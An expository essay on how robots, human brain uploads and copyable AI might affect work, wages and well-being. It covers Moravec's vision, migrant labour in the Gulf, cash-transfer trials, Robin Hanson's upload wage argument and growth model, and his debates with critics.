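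Foreign workers live under the *kafala* system, in which a local sponsor, usually the employer, is responsible for the worker's right to stay. Sponsors have often held workers' passports and decided whether they could change jobs. Some states have loosened these rules, but low-paid workers have gained least. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf Countries Conflict Hardships Leave Migrants in Limbo* (2026) draws on interviews with 38 migrants during the regional war that spring. A delivery rider in Qatar had to work twelve hours a day and deliver at least ten orders. A chef from Nepal said that people pay the equivalent of $2,000 or more to get such jobs, usually with borrowed money, and that hotels were now sending staff on unpaid leave. Human Rights Watch's *UN Experts Sound Alarm Over Saudi Arabia's Abusive Labor Governance System* (2026) lists wage theft and unexplained deaths among the abuses that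 continue despite reforms.

The contented society Moravec saw in Kuwait included only a minority of the people who lived there. The treatment of migrants is not in itself an argument against the future he described, because if robots feel nothing, they would not suffer as the migrants did.

Kuwaiti citizens also have jobs. About 80 percent of those who work are employed by the government (Arab Times 2026), while foreigners hold 96 percent of private jobs. Kuwait could simply send its citizens money, but it gives most of them a salaried job, which also provides colleagues, a title and somewhere to go in the morning. Kuwait is therefore evidence about life with an undemanding job, which may be quite different from life with no job.

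Gulf governments are now trying to move citizens into private companies. The IMF has advised Kuwait to cap government hiring and narrow the gap between public and private pay. The reasons are mainly financial, since populations have grown and oil prices are unreliable. Migration Information Source describes rising unemployment among citizens after 2008, with some falling into poverty. A robot economy that kept growing might not face the same financial pressure, so the reforms are weak evidence that the easy life made anyone unhappy.

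### Swiss voters and Swedish lottery winners

The Swiss case supports Moravec least, because the Swiss can't be said to have drifted toward idleness as they got richer. They have voted against more leisure when given the chance. In 2012 about two thirds of voters rejected raising the minimum annual holiday from four weeks to six, and in 2016 some 77 percent rejected an unconditional basic income for everyone. But the economy still needed workers, and many voters feared the cost, so they might choose differently if robots' output covered it.

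Moravec relied on general impressions of heirs. In *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), the economists Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen used US tax records to see who stopped working after an inheritance. Most single people who inherited more than $150,000 kept working, but they were about four times as likely to leave the labor force as those who inherited less than $25,000. This fits Moravec's view that people don't need much persuading to give up a job, but it doesn't show whether those who quit were happier.

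Lottery winners are better evidence, because chance decides which players get the money. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect did not fade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller. The unearned money did not ruin the winners, although most Swedish winners also keep working.

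### What people do with a monthly payment

Alaska's dividend is closest in form to Moravec's pension, since it goes to every resident, including children, and has no end date. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. In *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2023), Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer used year-to-year changes in the dividend's size to estimate that an extra $1,000 per person reduces work by about 0.8 percent over a year.

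Jones and Marinescu think Alaska's dividend may have led some people to work less while creating jobs for others, because Alaskans spend the money in local shops and restaurants. In Moravec's economy robots would fill those new jobs, so only the reduction in human work would remain.

The payments in the OpenResearch trial were much larger. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), followed 3,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 got $50 a month for comparison. The people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and the share of them working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.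 In a companion health study, the larger payment reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but these gains were gone by the second.

A German trial gave 122 people who lived alone 1,200 euros a month for three years. According to results published in 2025, they worked about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, and were more satisfied with their lives. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a change in work as small as the American one.

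Most of these results address whether people keep working when they get money. Governments want to know this, but it would hardly matter in Moravec's economy. The important question for his plan is whether people who stop working are content, and the trials provide little evidence about that because hardly anyone in them stopped.

People who received temporary payments had good reason not to leave their jobs. A 30-year-old who gets $1,000 a month for three years receives $36,000 in total. Spread over the 37 years until she can draw a full pension, that is less than $1,000 a year, so leaving a job she will need later makes little sense. If the payments continued for all 37 years, she would get $444,000 and might decide differently. Alaska's payments last for life, but $1,500 a year is too little to live on.

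A trial also leaves the surrounding society unchanged. If one woman on a street gets the money and quits her job, her friends are still at work all day, and her neighbors may ask what she does. If the whole street quits, she has company and doesn't have to explain herself, but she loses the customers, colleagues and ambitions that a working society supplies. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has tried to include the neighbors by promising every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. After about two years, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that people were not working less overall, though many had moved from wage work into businesses of their own. But these villagers were poor and still had plenty of useful work to do, whereas in Moravec's villages robots would already have done that work.

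### Would people miss being needed?

In 1995, Platt raised with Moravec the critics' concern that robots would leave people permanently unemployable and feeling purposeless. Moravec was aware of this concern and saw no way to prevent that outcome. He thought it had already begun in Europe, where he put unemployment at around 15 percent and said it would essentially never reverse. The European Union's rate was nearer 11 percent at the time and had fallen to about 6 percent by the mid-2020s.

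He replied that work had made people unhappy in the first place, which would make losing a job a relief. "We have a Stone Age brain," he told Platt, and it evolved for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends who found their own food. People now live among millions of strangers, he said, and support themselves with unnatural tasks, like animals that have had to learn circus tricks.

The most direct test of this is an experiment in a refugee camp, reported by Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They worked with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had very few chances to earn money. They offered some paid work for about two months, gave others the same amount of money each week without work, and kept a comparison group. Because the pay was equal, any difference between the workers and those who only got cash had to come from the job.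 The job improved mental well-being substantially more than the cash did. When the researchers offered the workers more work without pay, 66 percent were willing to do it.

This counts against the circus-trick theory, at least for people with little else to do. Idleness is hard in a refugee camp, and a dull job can stay interesting for two months. Someone with money, friends and a garden might miss work much less. Still, many of the refugees valued the work itself even though they were poor enough to need every payment, so a generous pension would probably not replace everything a job provides.

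A tribe could try to supply the rest by giving people tasks. The refugees' job helped them even though it existed only because researchers had created it, but they had no reason to think a machine could do it better. People who run marathons don't mind that cars are faster, so some activities would clearly survive robots. But a nurse or an engineer might not feel the same about work that once mattered because a patient or a bridge depended on it.

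Besides appealing to the Stone Age brain, Moravec told Platt that people should speed up their own evolution to catch up with their machines. He rejected a return to simpler technology because most people would starve, and said, "We can change ourselves". This seems inconsistent with his 1993 essay, in which he argued that the tribal past had already prepared people well for life as the idle rich, because people who were already prepared would have no need to change. When Platt asked about people who didn't want any of this, Moravec answered that they would get used to it, and should enjoy it, since they would be able to live anywhere and in any way they wanted.

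## What happens to wages when workers can be copied?

Moravec's robots take people's jobs by doing them better. In Hanson's 1994 essay, an uploaded lawyer may be no better at the job than the woman whose brain was copied, but human lawyers still lose their pay because each additional copy costs little more than the computer that runs it.

Hanson guessed that designing a mind from scratch might be so hard that technicians would learn to upload people first. Some people would volunteer even if the scan destroyed their brains, and investors would pay for the scans because uploads could earn money.

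Copying lets the workforce grow as fast as factories can build computers, because a copy is ready to work at once, while a child takes about twenty years to raise and train. In a 1999 message to the Extropians list, Hanson compared this with two earlier periods. For thousands of years the economy doubled only about every 900 years. People could multiply much faster than that, so incomes stayed near subsistence. In the last few centuries the economy has doubled about every 15 years, faster than people could produce highly trained children, and incomes rose. Hanson expected copying to bring incomes back to near subsistence, even if the economy doubled every year, because workers could again multiply faster than the economy grew.

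### From one lawyer to twenty thousand

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy would have to start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. When wages are high, even a copy that starts out in debt for its own computer may earn enough.

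The numbers in this example are invented. Clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers regardless of the wage, so they hire more when pay falls. A human lawyer needs $15,000 a year for food and a room. A copy needs $4,000, of which $2,500 repays the loan for its computer and $1,500 covers power and repairs. Ann, the first upload, likes her comforts and won't make a copy that would earn less than $20,000. Bea and a few other uploads would settle for $5,000.

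| Stage | Yearly pay | Lawyers hired | Left over for a copy | Left over for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before uploads | $100,000 | 1,000 | – | $85,000 |
| Ann stops copying | $20,000 | 5,000 | $16,000 | $5,000 |
| Bea and her rivals stop copying | $5,000 | 20,000 | $1,000 | –$10,000 |

Ann adds copies until lawyers' pay falls to $20,000, which human lawyers can still live on. The copies of Bea and her rivals then push it down to $5,000, a third of what a human needs to live. There are now twenty times as many lawyers as before, nearly all of them copies of a few people.

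Hanson wrote that a few uploads willing to work for low pay are enough to push wages down, as long as there are too many of them to conspire. If Bea were the only one willing to work for less than $20,000, her copies could stop multiplying when pay fell just below that and keep it there. A rival with the same low minimum would prevent this by filling the jobs that Bea left open.

Before his 2016 book came out, Hanson described the resulting wage in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* as the sum of the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million, each copy's share is $1,000 with 1,000 copies but only $50 with 20,000. A long and expensive education would therefore no longer keep a profession's pay high.

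Hanson expected some delays because people learn most of a job by working alongside colleagues, and the first uploads would lack ordinary bodies. A trade that depends on creativity might not want ten thousand copies who think alike, although he thought this sameness could help copies build a reputation in contract law. He expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers'.

### Why hard lives would become normal

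Few people today would agree to live as Bea's copies do. Hanson accepted that this reluctance would stop the fall in wages if typical values stayed the same, but he expected those values to change even if no upload changed her mind. Bea keeps copying herself after Ann stops at $20,000, so Ann's attitudes become rare in the profession.

The same thing can happen among humans. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century, and the worry that such groups will eventually make up most of the population. But this takes many generations, and children pick up ideas from people other than their parents. A new copy, by contrast, has exactly the values of its original and can itself be copied as soon as someone pays for another computer.

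Lenders would speed this up. A bank that finances copies wants its money back, so it would rather lend to Bea, who will keep working if pay falls, than to Ann, who may give up. Hanson also thought that someone might use drugs or even torture to alter copies, restarting them from the same saved state until a method worked. He didn't advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary people's values varied enough to make such experiments unnecessary.

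Attitudes to death would shift too. Suppose a copy could take on a venture that will probably fail. If it fails, the copy will run out of money and lose its computer. An upload who considers this dying will refuse. Another may think it hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since she loses only the experiences since the last copy. She will accept, and when a venture succeeds she can afford more copies. Uploads who wanted to raise children would fall behind in numbers, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper.

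This does not leave workers as poor as possible. Suppose Bea's copies spend $600 of their spare $1,000 on holidays, without which they would get a quarter less work done, and the other $400 on a virtual garden that makes no difference to their work. Cora takes the same holidays but doesn't want a garden, so she can do the same work for $4,600 and take Bea's clients. Dora gives up both the garden and the holidays, so she gets a quarter less work done. At Cora's rates she earns only $3,450, which doesn't cover her $4,000 in costs, and she goes out of business.

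Hanson called spending like the garden "frills" and expected it to disappear, while leisure that paid for itself would survive. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having them around would be numerous for a while, then lose out to those who invested more carefully. Wages would stop falling once any further cut in living standards would reduce the copies' output so much that they could no longer cover even their lower costs. Hanson expected these conditions to last until AI could compete with uploads or people learned to redesign minds, and he did not try to predict what would happen after that.

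### What Hanson advised

Hanson wanted governments to allow copying because total wealth would rise. People who owned shares, land or loans to uploads could gain more from those assets than they lost in wages, a claim he later examined with a formal growth model. He also didn't think the copies had been wronged. In his view, an upload who makes many poor copies prefers them to a single rich one, much as parents prefer children to more leisure.

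If voters insisted on action, he preferred taxing copies to banning them, because wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. But he warned in a footnote that this would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich" if you count each copy separately. Suppose the government charges $500 a year per copy and gives the money to the thousand human lawyers who lost their jobs. Bea's copies won't work for less than $5,000 after tax, so pay rises to $5,500 and clients hire about 18,200 lawyers instead of 20,000. Each former lawyer receives about $9,100 a year, nearly twice what a copy keeps. In the long run clients would bear the tax through higher fees, but at first it would fall on copies who were already in debt for their computers and couldn't easily stop working.

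He also advised against delay, because it would make the change more sudden and its results more unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up the scanning, so the first uploads could multiply as soon as they came. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job before anyone else had a chance.

He thought uploads should live and work among ordinary people and borrow and lend through the same banks, because groups that are part of a society seldom revolt against it. He thought it especially unwise to treat uploads as property.

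Hanson advised individuals to hold varied assets such as mutual funds and real estate, to look for ways to sell part of their future wages, and to save more if they couldn't do either. They would have to start early, because a lawyer who can save $20,000 a year while earning $100,000 could save nothing if her pay fell to $5,000. Once investors expect uploads, they will also pay very little for a share of her future earnings. The advice is of little use to people with nothing to invest. Hanson told Gizmodo that such people might or might not get charity from other humans, and that charity from uploads might consist mainly of a chance to become an upload.

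### The mailing-list debate

In July 2000 Hal Finney, who had commented on a draft of the essay, told Hanson that uploads might all prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. But each upload might still be willing to make one or two more copies of itself, and together those copies would lower everyone's pay.

Hanson replied the same day that this was only a *pecuniary externality*, an effect on other people that comes through prices. When a second bakery opens and bread gets cheaper, the first bakery earns less on each loaf, but its customers save the same amount. More copies likewise hurt competing workers and help employers, with an overall gain. He added that some redistribution would make every creature better off.

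This is a good answer to the claim that copying makes the world poorer, but Finney had asked whether the uploads themselves would be happy with the outcome. Ann agreed to make copies expecting them to earn $20,000. When Bea's copies bring pay down to $5,000, Ann's copies are left with a life she had decided wasn't worth creating, and nobody has to compensate them.

Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, asked Hanson why anyone would let their skills be copied if they then had to compete with the copies. Hanson answered that competition always has losers, but in the simplest models the winners gain more than the losers lose, so the winners could pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off. He admitted that such payments are usually not arranged, but said people could protect themselves by diversifying their assets.

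The lawyers fit this model. Clients save $95 million a year on work they were already buying. They also buy a great deal of work that used to be too expensive, which is worth about $205 million more to them than they pay for it. Clients therefore gain $300 million, while the human lawyers lose at most the $100 million they used to earn. But a former lawyer who owns nothing and has no use for cheap contracts gets none of this gain.

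Hanson (2000), in *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, assumed that running an upload would become cheaper than hiring a person while human labor was still valuable, and well before most people could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Companies would then create most of the first uploads, which would have a head start in filling jobs. Bradbury also asked Hanson when computers would be cheap enough for this, and whether human labor might become cheap first because technology had lowered the cost of living. He added that environmental campaigners might persuade customers to prefer services from "real" people.

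Hanson replied that wages had been rising for centuries and computer costs had been falling for decades, so he saw no reason to expect wages to fall faster than computer costs unless uploads or AI were already widespread. He also didn't think preaching would do much if an employer could hire a human for $50,000 a year or an upload for $500. His argument is persuasive about the direction of costs, but it doesn't answer Bradbury's question about timing. If the computer for one upload costs $200,000 a year, nobody will copy Ann to earn $100,000.

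Bradbury also asked what use 15,000 copies of one accountant would be. He suggested that if companies copied 3,000 scriptwriters, they would then need 3,000 directors. Hanson replied that an upload only has to be as good as a well-paid human to be worth as much. A shortage of directors would also raise their pay, which would be a reason to copy a director.

### A minimum wage for uploads

The bioethicist James Hughes called the essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and objected, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Hughes edited, published their exchange.

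Hanson said he had forecast low wages without celebrating them, and had never predicted a ruling elite. He had started by assuming light regulation because economists usually analyze the simplest case before asking what various rules would change. Hughes doubted that the essay was neutral, with some reason, since its abstract recommends accepting uploads "or at worse taxing them".

Hughes wanted redistribution, and Hanson asked him who the poor would be. In the lawyer example, a copy of Bea has the lowest income, $5,000 a year, but can pay all its bills. A former lawyer who receives $9,100 from the tax can't live on it. If Bea has 10,000 copies and the government counts them as one family, that family earns $50 million a year. Hanson also counted the uploads that restrictions would prevent from existing, who would have nothing. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", though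 he later called the question of how to count copies a really serious problem.

They also discussed whether a government could enforce higher pay. Hanson imagined that an upload's hardware costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. An upload who hires 10,000 workers for a new business would then pay $1 million a year in wages. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself instead, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hanson therefore doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes thought that better technology would make surveillance cheaper, but he agreed that the rules would have to be global.

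Smaller improvements would be easier to enforce. Hughes suggested a law that gives uploads at least 30 percent of their computing time for themselves. On Hanson's figures, a year's worth of work would then cost $1.43 instead of $1, so cheating would save John Smith about $4,300 a year instead of $990,000.

Hughes and Hanson disagreed most about the value of lives that don't exist yet. Raising lawyers' pay from $5,000 to $20,000 would mean 5,000 lawyers instead of 20,000. Hughes would accept this, because he thought only existing people have rights and was willing to limit copying by law. Hanson thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he counted the 15,000 lawyers who would not exist as a reason against the higher wage, though not a decisive one.

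### *The Age of Em* and Bryan Caplan

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the scenario into a book and renamed uploads *ems*, short for emulations. The book adds numbers to the same wage argument. Once technicians have scanned about 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Each em earns little, but there are so many ems that the share of world income paid as wages rises.

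The 1994 essay emphasized capable people who would accept very low pay, whereas in the book most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who are about as exceptional as Olympic champions. These copies may work twelve hours a day, but they need not go hungry or feel pain, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Temporary copies do most of the work. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third of the computer time of one that also rests for sixteen, as Hanson had told Gizmodo.

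Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, accepts the wage argument. In Econlib (2011), he summed up their agreement as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon had argued that population growth makes people richer, and Thomas Malthus that it keeps them poor. Wages would fall to subsistence for everyone, but humans would also own land, capital and robots. One reader pointed out that this wouldn't help the many humans who own none of these. Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published when the book came out, repeated Caplan's view that Malthus was wrong about humans for centuries but would be right about minds that can be copied like software.

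Caplan (2016) objected to the book's account of how ems would live. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he argued that companies would copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and motivate them with threats of pain or death. He expected a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves, because neither most humans nor the law would regard them as human.

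Hanson had told Gizmodo that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. In the lawyer example, someone who enslaves a copy of Bea saves at most the $1,000 she would have kept. At the old pay of $100,000, the owner could have taken $96,000. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labor, and that they do not motivate the most productive people today.

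Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, published on Bet On It, that this evidence comes from workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. If terror makes captive workers more productive, an owner could profit from it even when wages are low. But one weapons program is weak evidence for a claim about most of a future workforce.

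Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 63 percent, and only 31 percent after excluding disagreements that depended on ems being like robots. He also argued in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that, since the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect good treatment as ems or be killed against their will. But this protects only the first volunteers, and a later owner might not keep the promises made to them.

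### Copying an AI program

Much of the wage argument requires only that companies can copy workers cheaply. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as "synthetic labor" that companies can replicate almost instantly at a relatively low cost per copy. Hanson's wage formula applies to such programs too, but the programs don't require any minimum pay. If several companies offer equally good programs, the price of the work can fall to the cost of the hardware plus a small share of the training cost. A company with the only capable program could charge just under what a human costs.

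In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett reaches Hanson's conclusion about human wages without assuming uploads. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes the reasoning, AI workers could multiply faster than factories and other equipment, so each additional worker would add less to output. In a bakery with one oven, the tenth baker adds hardly any bread. Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about 33 percent within 20 years and 67 percent within a century, but notes that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

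Hanson's account of changing values applies less well to AI programs. Uploads start with human wants, and competition favors those whose wants cost little to satisfy. Developers shape an AI program's behavior in training, so they don't need to find a volunteer who will accept a hard life. If the programs feel nothing, Finney's concern about quality of life doesn't apply to them. An AI program's earnings also go to its owner, whereas a free upload keeps whatever it earns above its costs.

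Hanson had expected uploads to arrive before human-level AI. Before the book, he asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole journey would take two to four centuries, so the book assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) rated a related assumption, that human-level intelligence is hard to understand, among the book's most uncertain.

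AI has since advanced much faster than those researchers' answers implied, and nobody has yet uploaded a human brain. Hanson acknowledged in 2000 that powerful AI might fill the jobs before uploads did. In another footnote to the 1994 essay, he wrote that his advice about assets would be the same in that case.

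## Can people grow richer while their wages collapse?

Hanson's advice to buy assets depended on the claim that owners of capital could gain more than they lost in wages. He had argued this only in words in 1994, but four years later he tested it with a mathematical model. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a message to the Extropians list, Hanson (1998) reported that growth could easily become ten times faster, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

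In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson added to a standard growth model *machine intelligence*, his term for uploads or AI programs that can substitute for human labor in general.

### How the wage comes to follow the price of computers

In the model, a year's output is

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, one percent more labor raises output by about a quarter of a percent, and in a competitive market labor earns a quarter of output.

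Hanson then wrote labor as L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machine intelligences, each of which does the work of one human. Ordinary computers complement human workers, so more of them raise wages. Both kinds of computer have the same price, P, which falls as technology improves.

To be worth buying, a computer has to earn the interest its buyer could have had elsewhere, plus enough to cover the fall in its price while she owns it. Each year, that comes to its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which prices fall. If prices halve every two years, they fall at about 35 percent a year. With interest at 5 percent, a machine worker that costs $125,000 has to earn 40 percent of that, or $50,000 a year.

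Suppose human workers earn $50,000. While machine workers cost more than $125,000, nobody builds them, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once the price drops below $125,000, investors build machine workers until pay for the work is just enough to justify the price of a machine. From then on, the price of computers determines wages. Two years later, a machine worker costs $62,500 and human workers earn $25,000.

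Hanson assumed a constant interest rate. If interest rates jumped when growth took off, machines would have to earn more, and wages would rise once and then halve every two years as before. Wages would avoid this fall only if interest rates kept rising rapidly.

### Ten years in numbers

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

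Without machine intelligence, technology adds 1 percent a year to output, population growth adds 0.25 × 1.5, and cheaper computers add 0.02 × 34.7, for a total of 2.07 percent. People also reinvest part of the extra output in capital and computers, which raises output again. Hanson's formula accounts for this by dividing the total by one minus the shares of capital and computers (1 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48). The result is growth of 4.3 percent a year, close to the rate that had been usual for the world economy.

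With machine intelligence, people can build labor too. The weight on cheaper computers rises from 0.02 to 0.27, and human population growth no longer matters. Technology and cheaper computers now add 10.4 percent, and dividing this by the new, smaller divisor of 0.23 gives growth of 45 percent a year. Compounded continuously, this raises output by 57 percent after a year.

The growth rates and doubling times below are Hanson's or follow directly from his formula, and the ten-year figures are calculated from them. The last column is for a variant in which only humans still do some of the work.

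| | No machine intelligence | Machines can do every job | Human-only jobs earn 5% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth a year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Output per person after ten years | 1.3 times | 78 times | 26 times |
| Wage after ten years | 1.3 times | 0.03 times | 5 times |

In the middle column, computer prices halve five times in ten years, and the income of a person who lives on wages alone falls from $50,000 to about $1,560. By then there are about 2,500 machine workers for every human, and human wages make up about 0.01 percent of output. But if humans as a group keep a fixed share of output, each person receives on average 78 times as much as at the start.

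One person will find it hard to keep a fixed share, because her holdings have to grow as fast as the economy. Suppose a worker earning $50,000 a year also owns $10,000 in stock. If the stock returns 50 percent a year and she spends 5 percent of its value, reinvesting the rest of the return, it grows by 45 percent a year. Hanson gives no interest rate, but investors would probably earn something like 50 percent in an economy that grew so fast.

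| Year | Wage | Spending from shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $500 | $50,500 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $1,200 | $26,200 |
| 4 | $12,500 | $3,000 | $15,500 |
| 6 | $6,250 | $7,400 | $13,700 |
| 8 | $3,100 | $18,300 | $21,400 |
| 10 | $1,600 | $45,000 | $46,600 |

After ten years, the worker who owns shares is nearly back where she started and getting richer quickly, if nobody has taken her shares. But in the sixth year, her income is only about a quarter of what it was. If she had started with $1,000 in shares, her income would fall to about $5,000 in the eighth year, and she might have to sell the shares to buy food. A worker with no shares never recovers. Total wealth grows the whole time, so a pension like Moravec's could support people through these years.

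The 45 percent is sensitive to Hanson's assumptions. If all three shares are a fifth larger, and general technology grows more slowly so that growth without machine intelligence stays the same, output doubles in less than six months. He also ignored wear and tear and assumed that new machines are ready as soon as someone pays for them, both of which overstate growth.

Hanson held the pace of technological progress constant even when the economy grew ten times faster. In one variant, he let technology improve with production experience instead. A fall in human labor's share from 25 to 24.1 percent then cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 24 percent, growth accelerates without limit. A model so sensitive to a change of one percentage point is not much use for forecasting, and Hanson went back to the version with a constant pace of progress.

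### Work that only people can do

Hanson thought some customers might pay for a real human to serve them, if only for the status. In his example, such work earns 5 percent of output. Growth is then somewhat slower, and wages eventually rise, because a fixed share of a fast-growing economy goes to a human workforce that grows slowly.

Wages would fall first, however. If people can change jobs freely, a fifth of them do human-only work at the start, since it earns 5 of the 25 percent of output that goes to labor. As machines lower pay in every other job, the other workers move into human-only work and lower pay there too. Wages halve in about two years. By then everyone does human-only work, which machines can't do, so wages start to rise by about a third a year. They pass their old level four and a half years after the start.

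Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call such work "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek point out, as Leontief did not, that although horses do a much smaller share of the world's tasks than they once did, total spending on them has not approached zero.

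Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, doubts that human-only work can support rising wages. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch. In his model, enough computing power can make up for that lack. A therapist therefore can't charge more than the cost of the computing that would replace her, because her clients would switch to the machine. People may keep some jobs permanently, but only because they do them cheaply enough.

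This disagreement is about what customers want. A patient wants to get well and will probably accept whatever works best. But people still watch chess tournaments to see other people play, although computers have long been far better at chess. In Hanson's example, work that customers want done by people has to earn 5 percent of everything the economy produces. Few chess players earn a living from tournaments. Korinek and Suh describe a related possibility in which the wages of an ever smaller group of superstars keep rising while most workers lose.

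### One job after another

In Hanson's first model, computers go from doing none of people's jobs to being able to do all of them. In his second, more realistic model, he ranks all types of jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, people do the rest, and computers take over more jobs as they get cheaper.

At the border between jobs done by people and jobs done by computers, a person costs the same as the computers that could replace her. If a computer costs $1,000 a year and a person does as much as 40 computers in the border job, the wage is $40,000. Suppose that two years later a computer costs only $500 a year. If the border has moved to a job in which a person does as much as 100 computers, the wage has risen to $50,000. If a person does only as much as 40 computers even in the hardest job left, the wage has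 fallen to $20,000.

Wages rise as long as people can move to jobs where their advantage over machines is much larger, and fall once no such jobs are left. Hanson noted that wages could keep rising forever if the human advantage in the hardest jobs had no upper limit. Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion, and add that enough hard tasks must remain as machines advance.

In Hanson's model, the wage is proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. When computers go from doing 5 percent of jobs to 10 percent, people's share drops from 95 to 90 percent, and output per person has to rise by only about 6 percent to keep the wage from falling. When computers go from 90 to 95 percent, people's share halves, so output per person has to double. This is why wages in the model can rise a great deal for a long time and then fall dramatically.

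The change could also be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Hanson calculated that if output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but wages fall by about a quarter because people have lost two thirds of the jobs they had. A third model, in which humans need education and computers need software, gives much the same results.

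In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculated what could happen by 2030 if AI took over part of today's office and professional work, leaving out advances in robots. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of this work and the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. Wages in the affected occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in all other occupations, such as those of electricians and construction workers, are 34 percent higher.

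Those gains and losses nearly cancel out, so workers as a whole earn about the same as they would have without AI. Total output in this scenario is 32 percent higher than without AI, but labor's share of it has fallen from 60 to 45 percent, so nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. The researchers do not say how likely this is. In their modest scenario, output is 1.6 percent higher. They also asked 10,980 American adults about their expectations for AI, and the median answers imply an increase of about 8 percent.

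### Did Hanson predict poverty for all?

Subscribers to the Extropians list started arguing about the paper within a day. Joe Jenkins asked why Hanson had assumed that the machines were slaves, and how the results would change if they owned themselves and kept their wages. Hanson replied that he hadn't assumed slavery and that his results were the same either way. Investors will pay for a new machine worker if they can recover its cost from its earnings, either by owning the machine or by lending it the money for its hardware.

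Mike Lorrey disagreed. He wrote that humans would live like aristocrats on the profits if the machines were slaves, and he thought this would be the better arrangement at first. Hanson answered that this might be so, but he couldn't see how it contradicted the paper.

In Lorrey's example, half of all workers are machines that earn nothing and half are humans who earn $30,000, so the average wage is $15,000 although no human's pay has fallen. He argued that human pay should even rise, because people who manage machines get more done. He concluded that his scenario contradicted the paper, which he read as predicting "poverty for all".

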